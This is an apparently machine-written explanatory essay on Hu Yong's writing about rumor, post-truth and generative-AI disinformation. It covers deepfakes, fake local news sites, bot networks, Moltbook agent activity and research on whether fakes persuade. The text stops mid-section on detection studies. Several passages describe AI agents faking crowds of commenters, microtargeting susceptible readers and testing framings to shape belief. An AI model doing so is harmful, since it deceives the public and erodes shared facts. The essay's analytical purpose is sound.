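# Hu Yong on Generative AI, Misinformation and Post-Truth

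## What did Hu Yong argue about rumor and post-truth before generative AI?

Hu Yong (胡泳) is a professor at Peking University's School of Journalism and Communication who has written about the Chinese internet since the 1990s. He joined the university in 2008 after nearly two decades in newspapers, magazines, television and online media, according to Peking University's *Current Faculty Members*, and his *Internet: The King Who Rules* (1997) was the first book to introduce the internet to Chinese readers. He welcomed the internet largely because of its structure. In an interview with the website Danwei, excerpted by China Digital Times, he contrasted older computer systems, whose pyramid shape gives the operator "dictatorial power", with an internet open to the public. He was more sober about politics. In an article on Chinese blogs, *博客在中國* (2005), he reminded Western observers that nothing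 in China advances far without a strong push from the government. He has since grown more wary of technology. He gave a video interview to the *Beijing News* in July 2026, and the paper's book review titled one clip *北大教授胡泳：为何从拥抱互联网到警惕 AI？* (2026) ("Peking University professor Hu Yong: Why go from embracing the internet to being wary of AI?"). A month later, in the *China Youth Daily* essay *AI时代，为什么要有“活人感”* (2026), he warned that algorithms which serve people only what suits them leave them fewer chances to encounter the unexpected.

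Hu had worked out his views on rumor and post-truth before chatbots and image generators reached a mass public. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who shares it, though Hu sometimes uses the word only for honest error. Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. A rumor is an unconfirmed claim that passes from person to person and may turn out to be true. Post-truth is a condition of public life in which emotion and prior belief shape opinion more than facts do. *The New Deal*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a very similar definition from Oxford Dictionaries, which made post-truth its word of 2016. Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that shows something that did not happen.

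### Rumor as a way of knowing

In the summer of 2011, China was campaigning against "rumors" on microblogs, which resemble Twitter. A volunteer group called the Anti-Rumor League had formed that May to debunk false posts, but many users distrusted it. The newspaper *Time Weekly* interviewed Hu about these efforts. The China Media Project (2011), a research program on Chinese media where Hu had been a fellow, published the interview in English and reposted it two years later, when the authorities began a similar campaign.

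Much of the interview is about what the word "rumor" means. The interviewer proposed separating merely inaccurate information from fabricated information, and using "rumor" only for the second. Hu agreed that the difference between error and fabrication matters, but he rejected defining rumor as deliberate fabrication. He said a rumor may hold "a particle of truth", and the person repeating it may have no bad purpose.

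His deeper objection was to defining rumor by motive, which lets people attack the speaker without answering the claim. Hu traced this habit through a long Chinese tradition of arguing from assumed motives, including the Cultural Revolution, when critics dismissed intellectuals as "literary prostitutes". He thought the practice often served to suppress free expression. If "rumor" means "malicious lie", an official who applies the label dismisses the public's question and takes the moral high ground.

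Hu traces people's willingness to pass on things they cannot confirm to uneven information. When something happens, some people know more than others and nobody sees everything, so early reports will be incomplete and often wrong. People try to reduce the uncertainty together by comparing fragments and testing guesses on one another. In this sense, rumor is "a form of knowing", a tool that communities use to solve problems. In his later paper on Covid-19, *「信息流行病」的傳播機理* (2020) ("How the 'infodemic' spreads"), Hu credits the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani with describing rumor as collective sense-making, in which people build on one another's conjectures until they reach a coherent account of events. Some of those conjectures turn out to be true, and people who heard them early benefit. In the same passage, Hu cites his own 2009 article, "Rumor as a Form of Social Protest" (谣言作为一种社会抗议), for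 the view that rumor can be a form of rational action.

A false rumor can therefore still show what people fear, what they cannot explain and whom they no longer believe. The reference to protest in the 2009 title fits this reading. Jun Liu's study of rumors spread by mobile phone in China also supports it. Liu interprets forwarding these rumors as opposition to censorship, and above all as resistance to officials who use the accusation of "rumor" to silence other voices.

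Hu also rejected the common comparison of rumor to disease. It implies that people adopt beliefs easily and pass them on without thought, a view he called arrogant. He saw rumors as "a normal part of society" and thought no government could rid microblogs of them. He compared the microblog to a village market, where everyone mills about and anyone may speak.

The theory is better at explaining why rumors appear than which of them survive. On survival, Hu relied on the crowd. He argued that microblogs have so many users, with such varied expertise and contacts, some of them eyewitnesses, that somebody who knows better will usually see an error. When the interviewer asked whether a crowd might have blind spots, Hu acknowledged an old, opposing view but did not say which view was right. He named Gustave Le Bon, the French theorist of crowds, and mentioned Hitler's Germany and the Cultural Revolution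 as the usual examples of collective foolishness.

### Why control breeds rumor: the Wenzhou collision

Hu (2011) argued that when rumor fills gaps in what people know, whoever created the gaps bears some of the blame. His essay, *Control, the soil that nurtures rumor*, appeared in the *Economic Observer* on August 12, 2011. Under the policy of "correct guidance of public opinion", he wrote, Chinese newspapers and broadcasters select news about major events by whether it endangers social stability, without considering the public's right to know or danger to life and property. Audiences notice this and discount official news. When something sudden happens, they turn to word of mouth, instant messages, forums and microblogs, which are also faster. Hu described the result as a state in which "news looks like rumor and rumor looks like news". In his account, the government then cracks down on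 rumors that its own policy has encouraged, a contradiction it cannot resolve. He traced the evidence back to the SARS epidemic of 2003, when officials suppressed reporting.

His main example was the collision of high-speed trains near the city of Wenzhou on July 23, 2011, then only weeks old. People wanted accurate news quickly, and *Time Weekly*'s interviewer suggested to Hu that the government had been extremely negligent in providing it and had even wanted to cover up the disaster. Hu agreed that rumors in his sense had emerged from that shortage. As part of the official response, *People's Daily Online* published a list of eight big rumors about the crash on July 28. The next day, a second round of propaganda directives effectively ended a week of heated public discussion of official negligence. On August 3, the state broadcaster, China Central Television, ran a report on where the "ethical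 bottom line" on microblogs lay, featuring a user called "Guo Yao" who had posed as a crash victim's relative.

By its own account, the Anti-Rumor League had debunked more than a hundred rumors since May, but it relied on government news releases to debunk those about Wenzhou. Li Mu, one of its core figures, later admitted that the group had trusted the Ministry of Railways too much. Critics accused it of pursuing popular rumors and sparing official ones. Hu agreed, and pointed out that one founder, Dou Hanzhang, described himself on his microblog as someone who speaks on behalf of the government. Hu thought official lies outpaced popular rumors and obstructed the truth more than anything else, so a group whose slogan was "serving the truth" had to say which of the two was the bigger obstacle.

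The Wenzhou crash is good evidence of what happens when fact-checkers measure rumors against an unreliable source. It is weaker evidence that control causes rumor, because people also speculate after disasters in countries with a free press, and a single crash under one system offers no comparison. Hu's ranking of official lies above popular rumors also rests on episodes, including SARS and Wenzhou, rather than on a count. The man who impersonated a bereaved relative complicates Hu's argument too, because he was not trying to explain what had happened. His case does not refute Hu, who never claimed that all rumors are innocent, but a reader who saw "Guo Yao" on July 25 would have had no way to tell him from a real witness.

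Hu consistently gave internet users a role in correcting false information. In PKU News' *Interview with Hu Yong* (2010), he doubted that the government was the right body to deal with companies that spread false information about their competitors, because it "is not naturally neutral". He said netizens could supervise bad businesses themselves if they had enough rights, and that the important thing was "to liberate their power". In 2011 he called first for government openness and then for fair and comprehensive reporting, and left the rest to microblogs' ability to correct themselves.

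### The Covid infodemic

The pandemic tested that confidence. On February 2, 2020, the World Health Organization announced that an "infodemic" had accompanied the new coronavirus, meaning a flood of accurate and inaccurate information that makes reliable guidance hard to find when people need it. David Rothkopf, an American consultant, had coined the word in 2003 to describe the panic around SARS. In a paper published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in December 2020, Hu asks what had changed between the two epidemics. In 2003 only 6% of China's population could use the internet, and most people learned about SARS from traditional media, supplemented unofficially by text messages. By June 2020 the figure was 67%. Hu combines findings from psychology, network research and journalism into a single account with three kinds of cause, but presents no data of his own.

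Hu argues that social media messages come from friends, relatives and neighbors, whom people are inclined to believe, and reach them repeatedly through shares, comments and trending lists. Inside like-minded groups, members judge a claim more by who passed it on than by the credentials behind it. Hu calls this "particularized trust", a sociologists' term for trust limited to one's own group. He sees a wider shift from vertical trust, in experts and institutions, to horizontal trust, in peers. His example is the British voters for Brexit who said they trusted the people on their bus to work more than they trusted economists. He concedes that this shift gives ordinary people more say, but says it also leaves them more exposed to fashion and groupthink.

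Repetition and trust influence people who are already predisposed to believe. Psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more credible after hearing it several times, an effect called illusory truth. The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls the desire for a definite answer, whatever it is, the need for "cognitive closure", and Hu argues that fear increases this need in everybody. When frightened readers also have confirmation bias, the habit of favoring claims that fit their existing beliefs, they settle early on a simple story and then resist new facts. Conspiracy theories do well under these conditions because they replace a mindless virus with a recognizable villain, such as Bill Gates, a foreign army or the 5G network. Too much information has a similar effect, since people who cannot sort through it all fall back on the explanation that takes the least effort.

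Hu's strongest evidence on emotion is a 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They followed 126,000 contested news stories tweeted by some three million users, and found that false stories reached 1,500 people about six times as fast as true ones. Replies to false stories expressed surprise and disgust, while replies to true stories expressed sadness and trust. The sample includes only disputed stories on one platform, so the figure does not describe news in general. It also measures how fast stories spread, not whether people believed them.

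The technology amplifies all this. Ranking systems promote whatever holds attention, and alarming posts hold it well. Networks of automated accounts are cheap to rent and can make a fringe opinion look popular. Governments, companies and interest groups use both, and Hu calls this organized use the "weaponization" of information. Yet he writes that the audience is always the most important element in the system, because without ordinary human biases to exploit, no number of bots could spread a falsehood effectively.

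Another cause, partly social and partly political, is the loss of respect for expertise. A society that depends on specialists needs people to respect knowledge they do not share, and Hu thinks that a medium in which everyone can speak publicly erodes this respect. Covid restored some of it, as people turned to doctors and scientists. But Hu also makes an argument his readers in 2011 would have recognized, that professionals face contempt from bureaucracies too. He quotes the sociologist Zhou Xueguang on the serious consequences when experts cannot maintain independent judgment against political logic.

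### What the mixture of true and false does

Hu saw outright invention as a small part of the Covid misinformation problem. He cites an April 2020 Reuters Institute study which found that most misinformation about the virus reworked existing and often true material. One example is a real video of a Chinese woman eating bat soup, which was filmed in Palau in 2016 but passed online as proof that Chinese eating habits had caused the pandemic. It kept spreading after it was debunked because it suited a prejudice that viewers already held.

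Hu then turns from such cases to politics, concluding that an infodemic spreads so many untruths that people feel they cannot know the truth at all. He argues that its aim is not to persuade people of one false thing, and that the resulting uncertainty suits those who would rather not answer for their conduct. The journal editors' afterword, *編後語* (2020), summarizes the paper similarly: when true and false information circulate together, the public struggles to establish what happened, and people with other purposes can practice post-truth politics.

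Hu traces post-truth to two sources, the powerful and, more recently, the public. For the first, he cites Hannah Arendt's essay on the Pentagon Papers, the secret American record of the Vietnam War. Arendt argued that when rulers lie so often that the public can no longer tell true from false, people stop believing in truth at all. The second source became visible during the pandemic, when many people rejected the best available science because it was not "useful" to them or contradicted their feelings, and distrust spread among users without any ruler directing it. Hu draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm to describe the resulting state of mind. Fromm described modern people as cynical about everything they read, yet naively ready to believe whatever someone tells them with authority.

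The conclusion about aims is the weakest part of the argument. Much of Hu's evidence concerns anxious people who forward things to their families with no plan to create a vacuum. The claim is stronger if it is about effects, but even then his best sources measure how falsehoods travel and why people find them credible, not whether people stop believing that facts can be established. Hu writes that many people now see no real difference between serious news and fake news, and that this attitude corrupts public discussion more than the original falsehoods did. He offers no survey or experiment to support this idea, which his later writing on AI would build on.

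### From defending rumor to worrying about facts

In 2011 Hu defended the public's guesswork against officials who concealed information. By 2020 he saw that public as part of the problem. The microblog crowd whose pooled knowledge was supposed to catch errors had split into tribes that reward agreement, and the question about Le Bon that he had left open now had a fairly gloomy answer. He had earlier objected to describing rumor as a disease, but he now organized a whole paper around a word formed from "epidemic" and quoted the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski's remark that an outbreak needs enough susceptible people. Many of the falsehoods in the 2020 paper circulated in the United States, where no propaganda department had kept news from the public, so official control cannot be the only condition that allows rumor to spread.

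Hu did not retract his earlier defense of rumor. The Covid paper still calls rumor a natural response to uncertainty and says that the infodemic was not wholly irrational. In keeping with the Wenzhou essay, it also warns that weaponization has two stages. States and others first spread false information, then use the flood of falsehood as an excuse to tighten control over what people may say. The paper's last sentence says that nobody can manage a society full of risks without the free flow of information. By then, Hu wanted to protect unofficial speech from the authorities and to protect shared facts from what networks do with unofficial speech, but he offered no rule for cases in which these aims conflict.

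## How does Hu Yong think generative AI makes false information worse?

In his 2020 paper on Covid, Hu put people's own biases first and treated technology as an amplifier. He turned to the supply of falsehoods in *AI-Driven Disinformation*, published in the January 2024 issue of the *Nanjing Journal of Social Sciences*, a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT. In the abstract, Hu writes that new AI capabilities are rapidly increasing the quantity, speed, diversity and virality of disinformation by automating both content creation and the running of campaigns, and that they erode trust in verifiable facts.

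Hu does not define quantity, speed, diversity or virality in the paper's abstract. Increases in quantity and speed follow fairly directly from automation, since a program can write hundreds of versions of a story in the time a person needs for one. Diversity could mean more formats, such as video and cloned voices alongside text, or more versions of the same claim. Virality is the part of the claim that most needs evidence, because it depends on readers sharing a story, and automation alone gives them no reason to do so.

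### Four routes to false information

In the abstract, Hu names four means by which AI produces, reworks and spreads disinformation, but does not elaborate on them: deepfakes, large language models, AI-enhanced social bots and microtargeting. He discusses text, bots and targeting further in a 2026 *China Youth Daily* essay, *当AI开始操控情绪，人类该担何责* ("When AI starts to manipulate emotions, what responsibility should humans bear?"), which the news site Huanqiu republished on June 1.

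Unlike a rumor, a deepfake supplies apparent evidence. Current tools can swap faces, match a speaker's lips to new words, clone a voice, and change someone's appearance during a live video call. Fact-checkers can expose mislabeled footage, such as the bat soup video, by finding the original, but a fully synthetic video has no original. In *Human Machine Reversal, Narrative Rigidity, and the Age of No Facts* (2024), Hu and his Peking University colleague Liu Chunyi write that deepfakes lead to a "no facts" condition. However, mislabeling footage is still easier than forging it, and was effective enough to mislead people in 2020.

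Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it easy to produce written falsehoods. Hu says that AI agents can use them to produce news stories, comments and social media posts quickly, in a tone that makes readers more likely to accept them. He and Liu also warned that, because a model draws on a vast stock of existing stories, its output may turn into "digital eight-legged essays", a reference to the rigid format of China's imperial examinations. This seems to conflict with Hu's claim, made the same month, that AI makes disinformation more diverse. Both can be true if the wording varies but the underlying story does not. A model can phrase one accusation in many ways, which may be enough for a propagandist to get past a filter that looks for copied text.

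Social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as ordinary users, are much older than generative AI. Hu acknowledges that large numbers of accounts on Facebook and X already post near-identical lines to promote cryptocurrency or conspiracy theories. An AI agent can write a post and also share it, like it and comment on it, creating what he calls a false appearance of activity. People treat other people's reactions as information, so these simulated reactions exploit the growing trust in peers that Hu described in 2020. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* similarly warns that one operator can cheaply run enough agents to make it seem that independent people have reached a consensus.

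Microtargeting means using data about people to choose narrow audiences and send each a suitable message. Hu says AI agents can analyze people's behavior and preferences and direct false information to those most susceptible to it, who are then less likely to recognize it as false. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, explains why such messages are also hard for outsiders to catch. Disinformation aimed at a mass audience had to go viral, which made it detectable, but with language models a propagandist can work more like a fraudster who writes a separate email to each victim. This secrecy limits virality, because a lie attracts fact-checkers once millions of people share it. A single campaign is therefore unlikely to gain on all four of Hu's measures at once.

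### From content to context

Most of the 2026 essay is about AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hu's main example is OpenClaw, known in China as "the lobster", which runs on a user's own computer and can read email, send messages and shop online. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a question, OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes it at intervals to review the situation and decide what to do next. Hu worries that agents with this much access to private data and outside networks are a serious security risk, but his larger argument is about public opinion.

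Hu's argument rests on the claim that machines can now generate context as well as content. By context (语境) Hu means the causal story around an event, its emotional mood and its social setting. Suppose a post reports that a town's reservoir is low. The water level is content. An explanation that blames a particular factory adds a cause, angry wording adds a mood, and fifty worried replies from apparent neighbors add a social setting. Hu thinks that whoever controls context can change the framework people use to understand reality, which is a deeper influence than persuading them of a single false fact.

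Hu contrasts this with traditional content generation, which he says provides only information or text. The contrast is too sharp, because human propagandists have always supplied causes and moods, and an ordinary chatbot can also write an angry story with a villain in it. Agents make the most difference to the social setting, because they can operate the accounts that reply, agree and share.

Hu calls the end point "synthetic reality". He describes systems that try out different framings of a story, measure the response, adjust their language and reinforce whatever works. Over time they create an environment that feels human but runs at machine speed, and it shapes people's judgment before they realize machines made it. Material that used to reflect human belief or consensus, he argues, becomes easy to manufacture there. Disinformation, misinformation and deepfakes then look more like a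 permanent structure than separate attacks.

Advertisers have tested and adjusted messages for years. Hu predicts that AI agents will run this whole cycle with little help, but he does not identify a political campaign in which they have done so. His examples show at most that some parts of the cycle exist. One is clawXiv, a site where agents post AI-written research papers. Hu says these papers copy the style and structure of scholarship without the inquiry, evidence or accountability behind it, but he names no paper and gives no count. He discusses a fake newspaper in Florida and a social network for agents in more detail.

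### The South Florida Standard

The newspaper example comes from an investigation that the Florida Trib published on May 14, 2026, also available as WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026). The South Florida Standard was a website that presented itself as a local newsroom and published three stories a day, including weekends. It listed a fictitious editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. AI generated the staff's headshots and biographies and rewrote articles from real outlets, many of them apparently from the website Florida Politics. When reporters began asking questions, the administrators removed the biographies and then took the site offline.

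Hu correctly reports that a 10-dollar domain name and a short prompt are enough for an AI assistant to generate a "local news site" in 15 minutes. Drew Chapin, who eventually acknowledged responsibility for the South Florida Standard, demonstrated the process for a reporter, and the result had a mission statement, a masthead, invented journalists and a supply of articles. The 10 dollars doesn't include whatever the operator pays for the AI service and hosting. A reporter at 404 Media ran a comparable test in June 2024 for $365.63, and that site published 53 articles in one day. The two sums may not cover the same things, but both are too small to deter anyone with a motive.

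Hu leaves out Chapin's motive. Chapin runs an online reputation firm that helps clients push unwelcome search results down the page, and he pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors. According to WLRN, at least nine "reporters" on the Standard and two sister sites shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud. The site's administrators called any such matches coincidental. Chapin described the project as an experiment in how search engines rank local news and would not discuss individual clients.

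Hu also leaves out the result. Chapin said the experiment had not worked very well because search engines could distinguish a fake outlet from the *New York Times*. He said he had set up 17 such sites, with more than 3,500 web addresses between them and more than 44,000 visitors, which is about 2,600 visitors per site, or roughly a dozen per address. Cheap production had increased the amount of imitation news, but it drew few visitors.

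The case better illustrates Hu's idea of context. Much of the Standard's news seems to have been genuine reporting that the site copied, so the main fabrication was the newsroom, which gave readers a reason to trust the news. The case is a weaker example of an agent acting independently, since Chapin decided what the sites were for. Other imitation newsrooms have published falsehoods. Vescera (2026), in *Inside a Surrey 'local news' site run by AI*, found that a Canadian site called Surrey Speak had run a story containing false information about the Vancouver politician William Azaroff, along with an AI-generated picture of a real murder victim.

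### How many "pink slime" sites are made by AI?

Hu places the South Florida Standard in a group of sites that researchers call "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler. He writes that by June 2024 the United States had 1,265 such sites and 1,213 daily newspapers. Both figures appear in the Florida investigation, which took them from the ratings company NewsGuard.

NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) defines pink slime as websites that present themselves as neutral local news but have ties to partisan groups or hostile governments. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) describes them as sites with hidden funding or a concealed political purpose. Neither definition requires AI, so a site staffed entirely by people can qualify, and counts of pink slime sites do not measure how many sites are AI-made. NewsGuard's list of operators includes Metric Media and Courier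 Newsroom, two American partisan networks.

A network that used AI pushed the number of pink slime sites past the number of daily newspapers. NewsGuard attributes 64 of the 1,265 sites, about 5%, to this pro-Russian network, which was apparently the work of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. Without those 64, the count would have been 1,201, slightly below the number of dailies. Other networks may also have used AI, but NewsGuard gives no figure for them.

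Hu gives the figure of 1,265 right after mentioning an AI-made site, so a reader could easily conclude that AI had built more than a thousand fake newspapers. The news report *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) also gives the figure right after a statement that AI powers many of the sites that imitate news outlets. The South Florida Standard might not meet NewsGuard's definition, because the reporters connected it to a reputation business rather than a party or a government.

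The number of sites is also a poor measure of how many people read them. Kevin DeLuca, a Yale political scientist, told the Florida reporters that researchers had found that pink slime sites do not get much traffic. He still saw "obvious political uses" for a ready-made outlet, which a campaign or company could pay to run a favorable article when it needed one.

Hu also cites the loss of almost 2,900 newspapers and some 43,000 newspaper journalists since 2005. Most of this decline happened before generative AI was available, but it fits his 2011 theory of rumor fairly well. In much of the United States, the collapse of the newspaper business has left an information gap like the one officials left after the Wenzhou crash, and AI has made it cheaper to fill that gap with imitations.

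### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Hu writes that humans can watch but cannot post there, and he calls its launch a fundamental change in the information environment. He cites Moltbook to support his claim that online interaction is itself becoming synthetic.

Humans could in fact post on Moltbook. A security failure exposed the site's database within days of its launch, and journalists found that anybody could use the exposed system to post as any agent. The 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed turned out to belong to about 17,000 human accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes these discoveries and estimates how much of the activity was autonomous. The paper is dated February 12, more than three months before Huanqiu republished Hu's essay.

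Li's method relies on the OpenClaw heartbeat. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. A person who steps in and tells it to post breaks the rhythm. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps that average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour give a ratio of 0.25, which indicates a regular schedule. Li applied this to the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times during a fourteen-day period:

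| Ratio | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

After the security failure, Moltbook shut down for 44 hours and every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li used this to check the method, expecting the accounts that people were actively running to return first. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

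Timing is still an indirect clue. A technical fault can make an unattended agent post irregularly, and a person can schedule posts at exact intervals. Li found no significant relationship between timing and promotional language or other signs of human prompting in the posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of 175,036 Moltbook agents over 61 days, more cautiously concludes that outsiders cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, because the site does not verify its accounts. Li's 15.3% is a rough estimate for the more active accounts in the site's first weeks.

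The posts that made Moltbook famous look even less autonomous. Agents appeared to found a religion and to declare humanity obsolete, and screenshots spread around the world. Li traced six of these viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The agents also had little conversation with each other. Of their comments, 93.8% replied to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented to another, the other almost never commented back. Hu's synthetic reality needs systems that respond to feedback and refine a story over time, and these shallow exchanges are poor evidence that the agents do this.

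Moltbook offers better evidence of simulated engagement. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, posting within fractions of a second of one another. This could have misled a visitor who judged the mood of the site by its comments. After the platform intervened, such activity fell to 0.5%, so basic moderation worked, at least against bots this crude.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which follows Moltbook until October 6, 2026, reports explosive growth for a few weeks and then a slow decline. This is only one website, and agents can do much more than Moltbook required of them. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thought the posts were a mixture of human writing, AI writing and AI writing on topics that humans had chosen. Fortune (2026) also quoted him as saying that the idea of agents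 performing tasks autonomously is "not science fiction".

Even an agent that keeps its own schedule works from instructions that somebody wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners on Moltbook use configuration files to set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s description of the result as "more puppetry than autonomy". This weakens Hu's account of the site, but it does little to reduce the danger of manipulation, since one person with a thousand agents can still fake a crowd. It also matters for Hu's closing question, which is how humans can take responsibility in a world where AI makes decisions. People seem to have made many of those decisions on Moltbook, but it was difficult to find out which people.

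## Does cheap fabricated content erode trust in the way Hu Yong says?

Hu's case against generative AI depends on a chain of effects that he does not set out in order. Fabrication becomes cheap, so more and better fakes circulate. People encounter them and cannot tell them from genuine material. They come to doubt verifiable facts in general, including facts that nobody has tried to fake, and public life suffers. Hu says more about the first and last steps than about those in between.

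| Step | What Hu states | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication becomes cheap | Hu's 2026 essay: ten dollars and a short prompt can produce a news site | Very little |
| More and better fakes circulate | *AI-Driven Disinformation*: AI increases their quantity, speed, diversity and virality | Evidence that fakes find readers |
| People meet fakes and cannot tell them apart | Hu's 2026 essay: targeted readers are less likely to recognize false content | Figures on exposure and detection |
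| People doubt verifiable facts in general | *AI-Driven Disinformation*: AI erodes trust in verifiable facts | A reason why doubt spreads from fakes to genuine material |
| Public life suffers | *「信息流行病」的傳播機理*: citizens struggle to establish the truth and hold anyone responsible | Evidence that people escape responsibility this way |

The difficult step in Hu Yong's argument is from fakes to general doubt. Someone who believes a fake video gains a false belief but no new reason to distrust videos. They begin to doubt when they discover the deception, or when they hear so much about fakes that they start to discount everything. The argument therefore works only if fakes are both convincing and widely known.

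### "No facts" and post-truth

Hu's most striking name for the end of this chain comes from the paper he wrote with Liu Chunyi for the January 2024 issue of *Exploration and Free Views* (探索与争鸣), a Shanghai journal. Besides discussing deepfakes, Liu and Hu argue that generative AI has created a new content ecosystem and changed how people relate to machines, and they take ChatGPT's biases as proof that the technology is not neutral. They also worry about formulaic machine writing, which the Chinese title describes as narrative going "stiff and dead" (僵死). This may matter for trust too, because readers often judge a source by its style, and style is a less useful guide if honest and dishonest writers use the same models.

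The Chinese abstract mentions deepfakes in one sentence, which says that they lead to a "no facts" condition and that this condition reveals the unintelligent side of intelligent communication. The English abstract omits this sentence, although "the Age of No Facts" remains in the title.

Read literally, "no facts" describes something different from post-truth. Suppose a recording shows a mayor taking a bribe. Under post-truth, the recording is genuine and anybody can confirm it, but the mayor's supporters do not care. Under "no facts", even a voter who cares may be unable to find out whether the mayor took the money. Liu and Hu do not make this distinction in their abstract, which never mentions post-truth. Other Chinese scholars, including Yu Guoming, Gao Yajie and Zhang Xueqing (2024), still use the term "post-truth" when they discuss AI-generated content, the mixing of true and false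 information and the breakdown of social trust. Yu, Gao and Zhang also think AI could help restore truth in news.

Taken literally, "no facts" is too strong. The philosopher Li Chunxian (2024), in *Will Deepfake Bring the New Epistemic Threat?*, argues that images never gave people knowledge independent of other people, and that people have manipulated recordings for as long as the technology has existed. On this view, video has always been a kind of testimony, and viewers have relied on whoever filmed, kept and published it. A convincing forgery makes the picture less informative, but viewers can still consider whether those people are trustworthy.

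Fact-checkers in Taiwan relied on such checks in 2024, when a recording circulated in which Lai Ching-te, then a presidential candidate, seemed to criticize President Tsai Ing-wen. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center (2024), detection software found no obvious edits and rated the voice as very similar to Lai's. Investigators at the Asia Fact Check Lab then traced the clip to an account on a Chinese platform that had posted falsehoods before. They also noticed that the speaker never paused or took a breath. They concluded that the clip was very probably AI-generated.

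Verifying a video takes time. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *“现实感”正成为一种阶层资产* (2026) ("A sense of reality is becoming a class asset"), retells a *New York Times* profile of Hany Farid, a leading expert in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. Someone sent Farid a video of an American-made missile hitting a school in Iran, where more than 150 people had died. He watched it at least a hundred times, measured the missile in pixels and checked that the sound of the explosion arrived with the expected delay. Everything pointed to a genuine video, but after a full day he would write only that he had found no convincing evidence of forgery. By then the video had 1.1 million views.

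This suggests that the phrase is best defended as "no facts in time," which is a more modest claim than Liu and Hu's and much easier to support. Experts can still establish most facts, but often not before the public has formed an opinion, and an expert who handles a dozen cases a day cannot check everything that people see.

### Do cheap fakes find an audience?

The best-known objection to fears like Hu's is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Simon, Altay and Mercier make this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). Misinformation was already cheap to make, free to read and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very little of it. A small group of active users, distinguished by strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, consumed most of it. Extra supply would matter if many people wanted falsehoods they could not find, and the researchers see no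 sign of that. Attention is also finite, so additional fakes mostly compete with other fakes.

They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved fakes, and AI can help honest journalists too. They calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. To see why the number is so large, suppose 98 of the 100 stories a person reads are reliable. A 10% gain for reliable news would add almost ten stories, and the two misleading ones would need a gain of nearly 500% to match it.

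Hu can reply that demand is not fixed. His work is about crises, when people urgently want information and have little of it. In March 2026, days after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, describe it as one of hundreds of AI-generated videos that flooded X during the conflict. Araud, who was not a committed consumer of conspiracy theories, presumably wanted to see what was happening, and a fake was available before reliable footage was.

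Simon, Altay and Mercier also concede that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. They mention that conspiracy theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, though equally easy to find everywhere. This pattern fits Hu's 2011 argument that people turn to rumor when they have reason to distrust officials. It fits his later emphasis on AI less well, because it suggests that corruption explains the theories' popularity better than the supply of fakes does.

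Taiwan is also a democracy, and from October 2024 the Taiwan FactCheck Center saw Chinese social media accounts produce many deepfakes of Taiwanese legislators and commentators. In one, the retired general Yu Pei-chen appeared to say that he would surrender if Chinese troops landed. His lips moved unnaturally, so a careful viewer could have spotted the forgery. But other users then quoted the invented remarks as though he had made them, and people who read only the quotes could not see that flaw.

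Evidence from elections mostly favors the skeptics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They thought people could have made equally misleading versions of the rest cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and still found little sign that AI had changed election results. In Poland's 2025 presidential election, AI images appeared in four of 23 viral videos that spread falsehoods about voter fraud, according to Nooze's *When Seeing Is No Longer Believing*.

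A fake released just before a vote is a harder case, because nobody has time to answer it. Nooze also reports that deepfakes in Buenos Aires falsely announced a candidate's withdrawal hours before the polls opened. Zhang Wenxiang (2025), a Chinese media scholar, cites a fake 2023 recording in which a Slovak party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. He argues that AI falsehoods can do harm without changing anyone's political views, since misleading people about what is happening may be enough. That supports Hu's view, but it also makes the harm difficult to measure, because a study of changed votes would miss it.

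### Can people spot fakes, and do fakes persuade them?

The evidence on detection supports Hu, and it has shifted in his favor. 环球时报 (2024), the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, relayed two older studies from an article on *Science*'s website. In one, 210 volunteers judged deepfake videos barely better than chance, though most were confident they could tell. In the other, more than 500 people identified fake voices about 73% of the time.

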